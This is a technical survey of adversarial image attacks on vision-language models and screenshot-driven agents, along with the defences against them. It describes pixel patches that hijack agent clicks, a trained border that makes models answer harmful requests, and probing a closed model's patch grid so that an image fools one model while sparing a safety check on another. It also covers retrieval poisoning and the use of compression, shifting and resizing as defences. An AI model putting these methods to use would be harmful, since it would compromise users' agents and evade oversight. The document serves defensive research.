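All five also need the model's weights, which is the hardest condition to get around. When Han and colleagues tried WebMirage images on models from other families, success fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models. So none of these results shows that a patch would work on an agent running Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose weights an outside attacker can't obtain.

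Companies that build agents on open models have less protection. WebMirage images succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on newer versions or close relatives of the model they were made for, and Seip and Hein found that PRAC also worked on fine-tuned versions. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own data shouldn't assume it is safe from an attacker who has the public version. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, though, since Malicious Image Patches failed on a sibling Llama model.

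An agent's screen size is hard to guess, and it affects how large an attacker's image is when it reaches the model. Suppose an agent shrinks every screenshot to 1280 pixels wide, and a web page displays the attacker's image 600 pixels wide. On a 1920-pixel screen, the image reaches the model 400 pixels wide. On a 2560-pixel screen, it arrives at 300 pixels, with every detail of the pattern a quarter smaller. Browser zoom also changes the size. An attacker could include several sizes in the optimisation, as Wang and colleagues did with monitors, but each added size makes the optimisation harder. Companies that run many identical agents in the cloud remove most of this uncertainty, because every agent may have the same screen size, browser and colour settings.

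Layout is the easiest part for attackers to learn, since anyone can visit a public website and copy its design. They can't predict the exact position of their image, but WebMirage and PRAC suggest they don't always need to.

An attacker who wants to reach one particular person would thus need a good deal of luck or inside information, but one who doesn't care which agent is affected needs less. Suppose that 5% of the agents that load a page run the model the patch targets, and that a fifth of those display the image at a suitable size and position. If the patch then causes harm as often as AgentHijack's did, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.203, or about one agent in 500. The first two numbers are invented, but the example shows how a fragile patch could still do damage on a busy page. Aichberger and colleagues similarly argue that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, even one success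 in a million would compromise hundreds of systems. That assumes almost every agent encounters the patch, which might happen if hijacked agents reposted it, a possibility the researchers raise but did not test.

Attackers who don't know the model also have simpler options. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) added harmless-looking icons to screenshots to draw an agent's clicks away from the right button, and searched for effective icons without gradients. Two sets of icons, each chosen using a different model, had success rates within about one percentage point of each other on every model tested with both. But a person can see an icon or read a written instruction, so a pixel patch is worth the extra effort mainly when someone is likely to look at the page or when a text filter would catch the words.

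## Patch grids and tiles in vision encoders

The patch grid is a likely reason AgentHijack's patch failed when it moved. An encoder lays this grid from the top left corner of the whole image, regardless of where the attacker's picture is, so even a small move gives each token a different piece of the pattern.

### Three ways to divide a screenshot

Some encoders resize every image to one fixed size. Gemma 3 resizes images to 896 × 896 pixels and turns each into a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, so each token covers 160 × 90 pixels of the 2560 × 1440 example screenshot, an area large enough to hold a button and its label.

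Others stay close to the image's *native resolution* and let the number of tokens vary. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL uses tokens of 28 × 28 pixels, so the image's width and height must be multiples of 28. Rounding each to the nearest multiple resizes the example to 2548 × 1428 pixels, or 91 × 51 tokens. Each side shrinks by less than 1%, but content at the right edge moves 12 pixels to the left, almost half a token. The token widths for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL come from Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026), whose attack, *SteeringFrames*, depends on them.

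A third group cuts large images into tiles. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) documents such a scheme for an open model family. An image with no more pixels than a 512 × 512 square stays whole. The software reshapes a larger image to the closest supported aspect ratio and cuts it into 2 to 10 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. If the software supports every grid of up to ten tiles, the closest match for the example image is four tiles across and two down.

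*TokenPacker* (2024) describes a similar scheme that adds a shrunken overview of the image to the tiles. LFM2's token counts suggest that it also includes an overview. Ten full tiles take 2,560 tokens at 256 each, and the stated maximum of around 2,800 leaves room for one more view.

| Model | Screenshot becomes | Area of the original per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 160 × 90 pixels | 256 |
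| Qwen2.5-VL | 2548 × 1428 | about 28 × 28 pixels | 4,641 |
| LFM2 | eight tiles of 512 × 512, probably with an overview | 40 × 45 pixels within a tile | 2,048, plus the overview |

If a program opens a confirmation dialog in the exact middle of the screen, the corners of four tokens meet at the dialog's center in Gemma 3. In Qwen2.5-VL, the center falls inside a single token, because both dimensions of the 91 × 51 token grid are odd. In LFM2, four tiles meet at the center, so each tile contains a quarter of the dialog.

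### When a cut runs through text

A cut between tiles usually does more damage than a cut between patches. Patches within a tile exchange information inside the encoder, but the encoder processes each tile separately. If a tile boundary divides a word, only the language model can combine the two halves.

Some older models even read text better when a patch boundary divided it. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) moved short numbers across the patch grids of five open models. Four of them, including LLaVA-1.5, read a number better when a vertical boundary divided it than when it sat entirely inside one patch. Horizontal boundaries clearly helped only LLaVA-1.5. A vertical boundary splits at most one character and sends the two parts to neighbouring tokens, whereas a horizontal boundary splits every character and puts the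 upper and lower halves far apart in the token sequence.

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coloured grids to the encoders of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 and trained a small network to recover each cell's colour from the encoder's output. The network did best on cells that lay well inside a patch and worse as patch boundaries interfered with them. This plausibly differs from the text result because a single colour fits easily into one token, while a number may benefit from being spread across two.

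*Mini-Monkey* (2024) calls the damage from tile cuts a "semantic sawtooth effect", which is more evident in small models. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a 2 × 2 split raised accuracy on science questions with pictures from 71.34% to 73.53%. But on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, every tiled version did worse than the untiled one, although tiling gave the model more detail.

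An attacker who uploads a picture has some control over where it is cut into tiles, because the cuts depend on the picture's shape. The attacker could keep an instruction inside one tile and let a cut run through a warning. Tiling can also change a picture's scale unexpectedly. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that its tiling algorithm occasionally rescaled small images by large factors. In a screenshot, the cuts depend on the shape of the user's screen. Under the assumption used above, LFM2 would divide a 1920 × 1200 screen into three tiles by two instead of four by two, which could stop a pattern optimised for the four-by-two layout from working.

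### When the overview and the tiles disagree

A model that uses tiles and an overview receives everything on the screen at two scales. If LFM2's overview has about as many pixels as one tile, it shrinks the example screenshot by a factor of 3.75 in each dimension. A 16-pixel letter is then about 4 pixels high in the overview and 11 in a tile. An injected line in small type would be legible in the tiles but not in the overview, which is the only image that would show the whole email around it.

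Zhao and colleagues' images could cause the opposite conflict. In the tiles, texture would largely hide the coarse letters. The overview would shrink a 512-pixel picture to about 137 pixels, small enough for models to recover some of the phrases. An attacker could also target the overview alone with an image-scaling attack, if the software uses a vulnerable kernel to make it.

No published study appears to have tested whether a model relies on the overview or the tiles when they conflict. The order in which the model receives them may matter. *MM1.5* (2024) notes that its language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so it can use whichever comes first while processing the other. *MM1.5* found that the two orders gave different results on ordinary tasks.

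### Finding the grid from outside

Hu and colleagues inferred patch sizes from the miscounts that occur when the cells of a coloured grid line up with the patches. On a 6 × 6 grid, Claude 3.7's accuracy collapsed at cell sizes of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, all multiples of 14, which suggested 14-pixel patches.

GPT-4o showed no regular drops, probably because it resized every image to one fixed size before cutting it. The researchers therefore put the coloured grid in the top left corner of a larger blank canvas. If the canvas is *L* pixels wide and the model resizes it to *S*, a cell *D* pixels wide becomes *D* × *S*/*L* pixels wide. The edges line up when that is a whole number of patches of size *P*, so the drops repeat at intervals of

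*T* = *P* × *L* / *S*

The interval was 14 pixels on a 448-pixel canvas, and 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels. All four results mean that the image size *S* is 32 times the patch size *P*, but they fit both a 448-pixel image with 14-pixel patches and a 512-pixel image with 16-pixel patches.

To choose between these, Hu and colleagues resized images to each candidate size before sending them and checked which version's answer more often matched the original's. Resizing images to the correct size should change little, because the model would have resized them to that size anyway. The 512-pixel version beat the 448-pixel one by 320 wins to 109 and won its other comparisons by similar margins. An input size of 512 pixels implies a patch size of 16, and the formula then gives 16 × 448 / 512 = 14, as observed.

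| Model | Resizing | Inferred patch size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | varies with the image | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | varies with the image | 16 |
| GPT-4o | fixed at 512 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | varies with the image | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | varies with the image | 16 |
| InternVL3.5 30B | fixed at 448 | 14 |

Hu and colleagues mostly ran GPT-4o at *low* detail, and OpenAI now documents the same 512-pixel limit for that setting on GPT-6 Astra, so the fixed size they found may come from the setting rather than the model. The 14 pixels inferred for Claude is half the 28 that Anthropic documents. Qwen2.5-VL has the same ratio, with inferred patches of 14 pixels and tokens of 28. Both models probably merge each 2 × 2 group of patches into one token, and the test detects the patches rather than the tokens.

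Hu and colleagues attribute the miscounting to aligned patches containing no edges, which leaves the model unable to find the borders between cells. This is probably only part of the explanation. In the *Grid2Matrix* experiment, the small network used the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B to recover every cell of a 32 × 32 grid that matched the patches exactly. The encoder had therefore preserved the colours, and the grid size can be worked out from them. But the complete model did little better than guessing on a 12 × 12 grid, so at least some of the failure seems to happen after the encoder.

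The full probing experiment took about 48,000 queries per configuration, but the pattern was already visible with about 200 images per cell size, or about 8,000 queries. Hu and colleagues put the cost of the smaller run at $10 to $50. The probing goes further than Trail of Bits' fingerprinting of the resizer because it also reveals how the encoder divides the resized image.

### Attacking one model and sparing another

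Hu and colleagues used the inferred settings to make adversarial images for one model that another would describe correctly. To target GPT-4o, they searched for a perturbation that would

minimise loss( image after GPT-4o's preprocessing ) − ½ × loss( image after Claude 3.7's preprocessing )

The loss is small when a model mistakes the object in the picture for one the attacker chose, so subtracting the second term favors attacks that fail on Claude. The researchers used three open encoders in place of the closed models. They changed 1,000 photographs by at most 8 levels per pixel, asked each target model to describe them, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each description matched the attacker's category.

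| Perturbation optimised for | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No particular model | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, sparing Claude 3.7 | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7, sparing GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Unlike the agent attacks in the last section, this one worked on closed models without access to their weights. However, the perturbation covered the whole image, and it changed only a description, not an agent's action. The inferred settings also added little on GPT-4o, where the general version already succeeded 78.5% of the time. The larger concern is that if a safety check runs on a different model from the agent, an attacker could try to make an image that affects only the agent.

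### A picture frame that changes a model's behaviour

SteeringFrames, published in November 2026, leaves the user's photograph visible and puts a decorative border around it. Bissenali and colleagues first compare a model's internal activity when it shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, with its activity when it doesn't. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal state. They then push the state along that direction, or remove the direction altogether, and record the activity that results. Finally, they adjust the border's pixels until the border alone produces similar activity, by minimising

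(error along the direction) + *λ* × (error in all other directions)

where *λ* sets the balance. The second term keeps the model coherent. Without it, Qwen2.5-VL returned empty replies to 307 of 313 harmful requests.

The attack on Qwen2.5-VL uses a 448 × 448 pixel image, including a trained border 28 pixels wide, the width of one token. The border fills 60 of the image's 256 tokens, and each of its pixels may differ from an ordinary picture frame by up to 32 levels. Training the border requires the model's weights, so the attack doesn't apply to closed models. Once trained, the border works on new photographs and questions.

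A border trained to make models comply with requests led them to answer harmful ones. On StrongREJECT, which grades the usefulness of such answers from 0 to 1, the average score for nine vision models rose from 0.05 to 0.39. On JailbreakBench, the average attack success rate for three models was 52.3%, compared with 5.3% without an attack and 45.7% for the best earlier attack, which replaced the whole image.

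Other borders caused less obvious damage. One made Qwen2.5-VL refuse ordinary questions, cutting its accuracy on a set of questions about images from 81.5% to 1.5%. Another made models give wrong answers without any sign of a problem. This second border still worked on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL for mathematics and coding, lowering their accuracy by 21 to 39 percentage points.

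People may not notice these borders. Fifteen volunteers compared trained borders with the untrained originals and found the trained ones more suspicious 60% of the time. The uncertainty range, 43% to 77%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

### Blur, compression and a two-pixel shift

On Qwen2.5-VL, a half-pixel blur lowered the StrongREJECT score of a border that had not been trained to withstand image changes from 0.39 to 0.16, without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary picture questions. Bissenali and colleagues then used expectation over transformation to train a robust version, applying random blur, noise and JPEG compression during training. It scored 0.57 on an unaltered image and 0.37 after a one-pixel blur.

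The table shows what a defender has to give up to suppress the robust border. The model scores 0.07 without any attack.

| Change to the image | Robust border's score | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 70% |
| Shrink to half size, then enlarge | 0.15 | 66% |
| Blur of 1.5 pixels | about 0.07 | 64% |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | about 0.07 | 60% |
| Random crop, mildest setting | 0.09 to 0.15 | 68% |
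| Paste at a random place on a slightly larger canvas | 0.09 to 0.15 | 69% |

Removing the border by blur or compression causes a loss of 6 to 10 percentage points. The last two changes cause a loss of 1 or 2 points, within the margin of error, because they move the picture relative to the patch grid and barely degrade it. In a further test, the researchers shifted the framed image by up to two pixels without resampling it. The border no longer lined up with the 28-pixel tokens, and the score fell to the same low range.

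A defender who can read the model's internal activity can also use a probe to detect a border. A probe that measured activity along the direction a border had been trained on detected it on 91% to 100% of prompts, with a 5% false alarm rate. The defender has to know which direction to measure and can't use this method on a closed model.

For an agent that works from screenshots, the shift matters more than compression. A web page can put the framed image at any offset from the grid, and with 28-pixel tokens there are 28 × 28 = 784 offsets. If all are equally likely, the image lines up exactly about once in 784 times. The attack as published therefore mainly threatens uploaded images.

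### Moving the screenshot on purpose

A developer could use this weakness as a defence by randomly shifting or rescaling each screenshot before the model receives it. The software would then reverse the change in the model's click coordinates. If it added 11 pixels on the left and the model clicks at x = 711, the real click goes to x = 700. Hu and colleagues also recommend random preprocessing to keep outsiders from inferring the settings, but they didn't test it.

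Shifting a screenshot seems to have little effect on average accuracy, but it makes individual clicks less predictable. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) added a 28-pixel border to the high-resolution screenshots of *ScreenSpot-Pro* and compared the clicks of GTA1-7B, an open model, with and without it. About 7.3% of the clicks went from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right. The average click moved by 193 pixels, much more than the size of a typical target. GTA1-7B is built on Qwen2.5-VL, so a 28-pixel border moves everything by exactly one token and may leave the alignment with the patch grid unchanged. The defence needs a shift of a few pixels, which could have a different effect.

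The same study recovers accuracy by having the model click in several enlarged crops and choosing the spot where most of the answers cluster. This raised GTA1-7B's accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7%, though part of the gain probably comes from the enlargement, and every extra view adds a model call. Voting across views might also defeat an adversarial patch that works in only one of them, but the study didn't examine attacks.

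Changing the scale reduces accuracy more. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) set the browser zoom to 70% and measured a loss of 3 to 8 percentage points in click accuracy for three 7-billion-parameter models, including GTA1-7B. That is comparable to the loss of up to 4.95 points that *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) measured for fixed compression or blur. A defence could use much smaller scale changes, which would presumably reduce accuracy less.

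Random shifts are less certain to stop an attacker who expects them. The collapse of SteeringFrames is weak evidence that they would, because Bissenali and colleagues never trained the border through shifts and call that "a natural next step". Their results with blur suggest that such training might work. The fragile border also failed after a tiny change in those tests, but training through such changes made it robust without weakening it on unaltered images.

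Research on image classifiers supports this. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), an adversarial patch lost much of its effect when it was moved by one pixel but stayed highly effective when it was moved exactly onto another square of the grid. Shifting a screenshot by whole tokens would therefore add little protection, and with 28-pixel tokens an attacker has only those 784 alignments to prepare for. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) centred patches on the points where four squares meet. This made the optimisation less effective on one classifier, DeiT-S, but the attack still reduced its accuracy to zero. In 2023, *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* aimed to make patches that work at any position.

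The images in WebMirage and PRAC kept working in several slots on a page. Those slots probably didn't all line up with the grid in the same way, which is some evidence that one image can work against agents at more than one alignment. A pattern that has to work at all 784 alignments may still be weaker than one made for a single alignment. Random scaling would make the attack harder still, because it changes the pattern's size as well as its position.

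How often the software draws a new random shift also matters. If a patch works at 5% of alignments and stays on the screen for 30 screenshots, drawing a new shift for each screenshot gives it a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, chance of working at least once. With one random shift for the whole task and a page that doesn't scroll, the chance stays at 5%, but a patch that happens to line up will work every time. If a single wrong action could do serious harm, keeping one shift for the whole task is safer.

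## Compression, blurring and rescaling as defences

Compression, blurring and rescaling change the pixels of an attacker's pattern, whereas a random shift only moves the pattern relative to the patch grid. They take little compute and need no access to the model's weights. How well they work depends largely on whether the attack relies on fine detail and whether the attacker expected the filter.

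### What JPEG does to a screenshot

JPEG software first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is

*Y* = 0.299 *R* + 0.587 *G* + 0.114 *B*

People see fine differences in brightness better than fine differences in colour, so JPEG software usually halves the colour resolution in each direction. A 2560 × 1440 screenshot keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only a 1280 × 720 grid for each of the two colour values. This hardly affects black text on white. It probably blurs text more when the text differs from its background mainly in colour, like the light blue on yellow that fooled Comet. The colour step can also mislead models on harmless pictures. In tests with optical illusions, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) found that JPEG shifted the average colour of some regions and left grey fringes that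 a model treated as real boundary lines.

The software then cuts each grid into blocks of 8 × 8 values and rewrites every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the next step, which divides the strength *c* of each wave by a step size *s* and rounds the result:

stored value = round(*c* / *s*)

The decoder multiplies the stored value by the step *s*, so any wave weaker than half its step disappears. Finer waves generally get larger steps, which range from 5 to 61 in the standard brightness table at quality 75. The table below shows the effect on three kinds of detail at that quality.

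| Detail in the block | Strength of its finest wave | Step | Strength after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 3 levels up and down | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Black vertical stroke on white, 1 pixel wide | 354 | 31 | 341 |
| The same stroke, 10 levels darker than the page | 14 | 31 | 0 |

The checkerboard vanishes because its other waves are weaker still. The black stroke survives almost intact. The faint stroke loses its finest wave but keeps several coarser ones, so it remains as a slightly blurred line. JPEG at this quality therefore doesn't reliably remove even faint text.

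JPEG compression removes only part of an adversarial perturbation. Random noise of 8 levels per pixel contributes roughly 8 to every wave. Rounding removes nearly all of that from the finest waves but little from the coarsest, which have rounding steps as small as 5. An attacker can therefore make a pattern survive JPEG by putting it into coarse waves. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) gives this explanation for why its altered images still fooled forgery detectors after compression at quality 50.

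### PNG, WebP and default settings

PNG is lossless, so it preserves an attacker's pattern as exactly as any text in the image. WebP has lossless and lossy modes. Like JPEG, lossy WebP halves the colour resolution and rounds frequency coefficients, but it first predicts each block from its neighbours and stores only the difference, so results for JPEG may not carry over to it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accept all three formats, so the agent's developer chooses which one to use. Playwright, a browser-automation library that many web agents use, saves screenshots as PNG unless the developer asks for JPEG. A developer who switches to JPEG may get very different filtering depending on the library, because Pillow's default quality is 75 and OpenCV's is 95. The quantization step for the finest wave is 50 at quality 75 but only 10 at quality 95, so the checkerboard in the table survives at 95.

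### From early hopes to adaptive attacks

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that JPEG compression often restored much of the accuracy that image classifiers lost to small adversarial perturbations, but was not enough against larger ones. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2018) proposed JPEG compression, cropping, rescaling and other image transformations as defences.

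Part of the apparent protection came from hiding the gradients that attackers use to search for effective changes. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the real JPEG step when testing an image, but calculated gradients as though the step had changed nothing. For random transformations, they averaged over many draws, as in expectation over transformation. Their attacks reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences. They examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hiding useful gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

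A test in which the attacker ignores the filter therefore measures only how fragile an existing image is, not how well the filter would work once attackers know about it.

### Filters against pixel patterns

Several recent attacks on agents fail against simple filters that the attacker hasn't prepared for. Ran and Zhao's MissClick uses a perturbation to make a model click in the wrong place. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a light blur reduced its success rate at hitting a chosen wrong target to below 5% on both models tested.

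Seip and Hein found a similar weakness in PRAC, their attack on product choice. Without a filter, agents picked the attacker's product 75% to 98% of the time across four sets of tests. A half-pixel blur reduced the range to 55% to 88%, and a one-pixel blur reduced it to 22% to 30%, close to the 20% expected from chance. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced one result to 22.6%, but success rose to 41.3%, about twice the chance level, when Seip and Hein included JPEG in the optimisation.

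*DRIFT* (2026), which uses a patch to make a robot's control model fail at its task, shows the same partial recovery. JPEG compression at roughly quality 50 to 60 or lower cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 12% on three of four sets of tasks. At quality 50, an attacker who optimised the patch through the compression raised the success rate from 2% to 28.7%, though the patch was still much weaker than without compression.

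These recoveries are probably closer to the minimum an attacker could achieve than the maximum, because each comes from one attempt to adapt an existing attack. Seip and Hein kept the pixel limit at 8 levels, while JPEG and blur can change individual pixels by far more. The picture frame trained to withstand blur, described in the last section, shows how much preparation can help.

Han and colleagues' WebMirage was harder to remove. They filtered every product image on the page, so the defence didn't need to know which one was malicious. JPEG at quality 75, a one-pixel blur and moderate random noise all left the attack's success rate above 75%, while accuracy without an attack stayed at 89.3% or higher. Filtering strong enough to suppress the attack also considerably impaired ordinary tasks. WebMirage's larger pixel limit and its optimisation through resizing may both push the pattern towards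 coarse detail.

Rescaling can help an attacker who knows the final size. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, optimised perturbations at full resolution and again with the image limited to about 200,000 pixels, the number in a 448 × 448 square. The goal was to make the model click inside a target covering 0.04% of the screen. On UGround-V1, the attack's success rate rose from 9.85% at high resolution to 23.30% at low resolution. On OS-Atlas, it rose from 0.43% to 3.66%. Shrinking the image left the attacker fewer pixels to alter, but evidently also made the models easier to mislead.

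### Filters against visible instructions

Written instructions should be harder to filter out, since any change that erases them may also damage text the agent needs. In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), Chen and colleagues optimised images against undefended models, then tested them against several defences. One defence re-encoded the image as a much lower-quality JPEG, and another was the halve-and-enlarge test described earlier. The table compares these with two defences that leave the image unchanged.

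| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve, then enlarge | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Tell the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Add the image's text, extracted separately and marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Both image filters helped more than one might expect against readable text. This may be partly because an attack counted as a failure if even one character in the tool call was misread. In some of the blocked attacks, the model may therefore still have attempted to follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker could respond with larger letters or shorter arguments, but Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to any of the defences. They also reported only attack rates, so it is unknown how the defences affected answers to ordinary questions about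 the same documents.

For Claude and Gemini, telling the model how to treat the text worked better than degrading the image. For GPT-5.5, the instruction barely helped, but halving the image and then enlarging it reduced the rate to 4%.

### Poisoned pictures that survive cleaning

Some assistants answer questions by first searching a database of pictures and captions. Ju, Chen and colleagues showed in *FAIRP* (November 2026) how to poison such a database using images alone. The attacker changes the pixels of an unrelated picture until the search system ranks it highly for a particular question. The database generates its own caption, which still describes the picture correctly. The irrelevant record then replaces useful evidence, and the assistant gives a wrong answer.

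The researchers took 100 questions on which the attack had succeeded and processed the poisoned images without optimising them again.

| Processing | Poisoned image still among the top three results | Attack still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 85 | 98 | 93 |
| Blur of 0.75 pixels | 97 | 95 |
| Crop 3% from the borders, then restore the size | 98 | 96 |
| Shrink to 90%, then restore the size | 79 | 74 |

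This attacker had not prepared for these filters, yet most of the attacks still worked, probably because the optimisation penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty is meant to keep the picture looking natural, but it also discourages the fine noise that JPEG and blur remove. FAIRP also does not strictly limit the change in each pixel to 8 or 16 levels. The filters were mild too, since JPEG at quality 85 rounds less than at the quality of 75 used against PRAC and MissClick.

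Ju and colleagues suggest that rescaling did more damage because it recalculates many pixels by interpolation. That can't be the whole explanation, since the cropped images were also interpolated back to their original size and 96 of those attacks survived. The test used only images that had already succeeded, so 93 out of 100 is a survival rate, not an overall success rate. The attacker needs the weights of the search system's image encoder, and images made for one search system rarely worked on another.

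### The cost on harmless screens

Filters apply to every screen, while attacks may be rare, so even a small loss of accuracy matters. The table shows results for models that locate a button or other element on an unaltered screen. The experiments used different set-ups, so only the before and after figures within each row are comparable.

| Model | Change to the screen | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
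|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | JPEG at quality 75 | 84.20% | 79.25% |
| OS-Atlas | One-pixel blur | 84.20% | 80.82% |
| UGround | JPEG at quality 75 | 88.29% | 87.50% |
| UGround | One-pixel blur | 88.29% | 87.66% |
| OS-Atlas | Shrink to about 200,000 pixels | 82.33% | 44.85% |
| UGround | Shrink to about 200,000 pixels | 86.81% | 70.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blur of 12 pixels | 22.0% | 16.7% |

The first four rows come from Ran and Zhao and the next two from Zhao, Chen and Wang. With JPEG compression, UGround lost less than one point and OS-Atlas lost almost five, so a team can't assume that a setting harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

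The last row comes from *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a deliberately difficult test. A 12-pixel blur makes ordinary interface text unreadable, yet it lowered the model's score by only 5.3 points. Replacing the screenshot with a blank canvas lowered it by 15.5. The model evidently relied more on layout than on labels. Click accuracy can therefore stay fairly high when the model can no longer read the text, and a team that measures only clicks could choose a filter that leaves its agent unable to read a warning.

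Models' reading accuracy can drop sharply as image resolution falls. *EfficientPosterGen* (2026) turned text into images at several resolutions and measured the errors when models read it back. At 192 dots per inch, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B both had error rates below 2%. The rates were 7.4% and 8.9% at 96 dots per inch, and 92% and 75% at 24.

Mild compression can matter when a task depends on small marks. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that varying JPEG quality between 70 and 90, a difference people can barely see, changed how models ranked on questions about points marked in a picture. Rankings on MME, a general test, hardly changed. Agents that rely on numbered boxes drawn over the screen may be similarly sensitive.

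### Dropping tokens instead of pixels

Some systems save computation through *visual-token compression*. After the encoder has turned the image into tokens, they discard tokens that seem unimportant or merge similar ones. This leaves the image unchanged but, like a crop, determines which parts of it reach the rest of the model.

An attacker can exploit that decision. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, built an attack called CIRA that lowers the priority of important tokens and raises that of unimportant ones. It also tries to keep the content of the important tokens intact, so that the model still answers correctly when it receives all of them. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without compression before the attack. Their failure rate is the share of these that it then

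answered correctly with all tokens *and* wrongly after compression

On LLaVA-1.5, which normally uses 576 tokens per image, the attack caused errors on an average of 20.35% of questions across four compression methods and three question sets. The rate rose from 12.04% when the system kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when it kept 32. With all 576 tokens, it was only 6.92%. The perturbation changed pixels by at most 4 levels, and creating it required the vision encoder's weights but no knowledge of the question or the compression method. A team that tested the model with all its tokens and then deployed it with compression would miss most of these failures.

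The researchers also tried a defence based on small shifts. The system makes four copies of the image, three of them shifted by 7 pixels along one or both axes. It ranks the tokens in each copy and keeps those that rank highly on average. Seven pixels is half of LLaVA-1.5's patch width, so the patch boundaries fall in different places on the shifted copies. With one compression method, the defence cut the failure rate from 18.22% to 3.39%. The shifts were fixed and public, so an attacker could easily plan for them. Optimising the attack across the same four copies brought the failure rate back up to 12.70%.

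Removing tokens can also improve safety if the system chooses them for that purpose. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed the image tokens that received the least attention from text tokens in a model's middle layers. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate for harmful requests from 20.38% to 33.67%. Four ordinary compression methods left the average between 19.76% and 22.68%, and one of them cut refusals on one benchmark from 19% to zero. The tests covered users asking for harmful content, not outsiders planting instructions.

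For agents, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on which screenshot loses tokens. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Where and How to Prune*, tested Qwen3-VL-2B on recorded Android tasks, where it chose the right next step 70.35% of the time. Keeping half the tokens of the current screenshot lowered this to 66.12%, and keeping a fifth lowered it to 54.61%. Pruning earlier screenshots reduced accuracy much less. With only a random tenth of their tokens and the current screenshot intact, the model still scored 68.42%. Shrinking the earlier screenshots to 80% of their width and height lowered accuracy by only 0.70 points.

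Training can reduce the damage. *ReVision* (2026) reports that simply removing tokens harms computer-use models trained on full images, and fine-tunes its own models to work with fewer tokens. Neither *ReVision* nor *Where and How to Prune* measured attacks, and the attack and refusal experiments used models that answered questions about pictures. Thinning out old screenshots is attractive to developers because it saves tokens, but it could remove an earlier warning as easily as an earlier injection.

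## Detecting attacks by comparing an image at several sizes

The filters in the last section are meant to destroy an attack, but a defender can also use resizing to detect one. A small copy of an ordinary image should show roughly the same thing as the full-size image, in less detail. If the small copy shows something new, somebody may have designed the image to change when resized.

Content is suspicious only if it newly appears when the image is shrunk. Shrinking any image makes small text unreadable, so a detector that raised an alarm whenever words disappeared would reject most web pages.

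Words that appear only in the small copy are much rarer, but harmless pictures can contain them too. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on optical illusions that concealed words or objects. The models recognised at most 5.36% of the hidden items at full size and at least 91.07% at 32 to 128 pixels. According to *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026), some commercial fonts now hide content this way.

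### Detectors for hidden pixels

The oldest detectors of image-scaling attacks shrink an image, enlarge the result and compare it with the original. The earlier example was a 4 × 4 block of pale pixels (200) with four dark ones (40) in the middle. Plain bilinear scaling shrinks it to a single pixel of 40, which becomes a uniformly dark block when enlarged. Twelve of the 16 pixels differ from the original by 160 levels, giving a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 decibels. An untouched pale block would come back unchanged. The detector has to use the same kernel and output size as the model's pipeline, or the hidden picture may not appear.

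*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines this test with two others. One replaces each pixel with the darkest in its neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and measures how much the image changes. The other counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The combination reached 99.8% accuracy with thresholds set from harmless images alone. Each test took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC.

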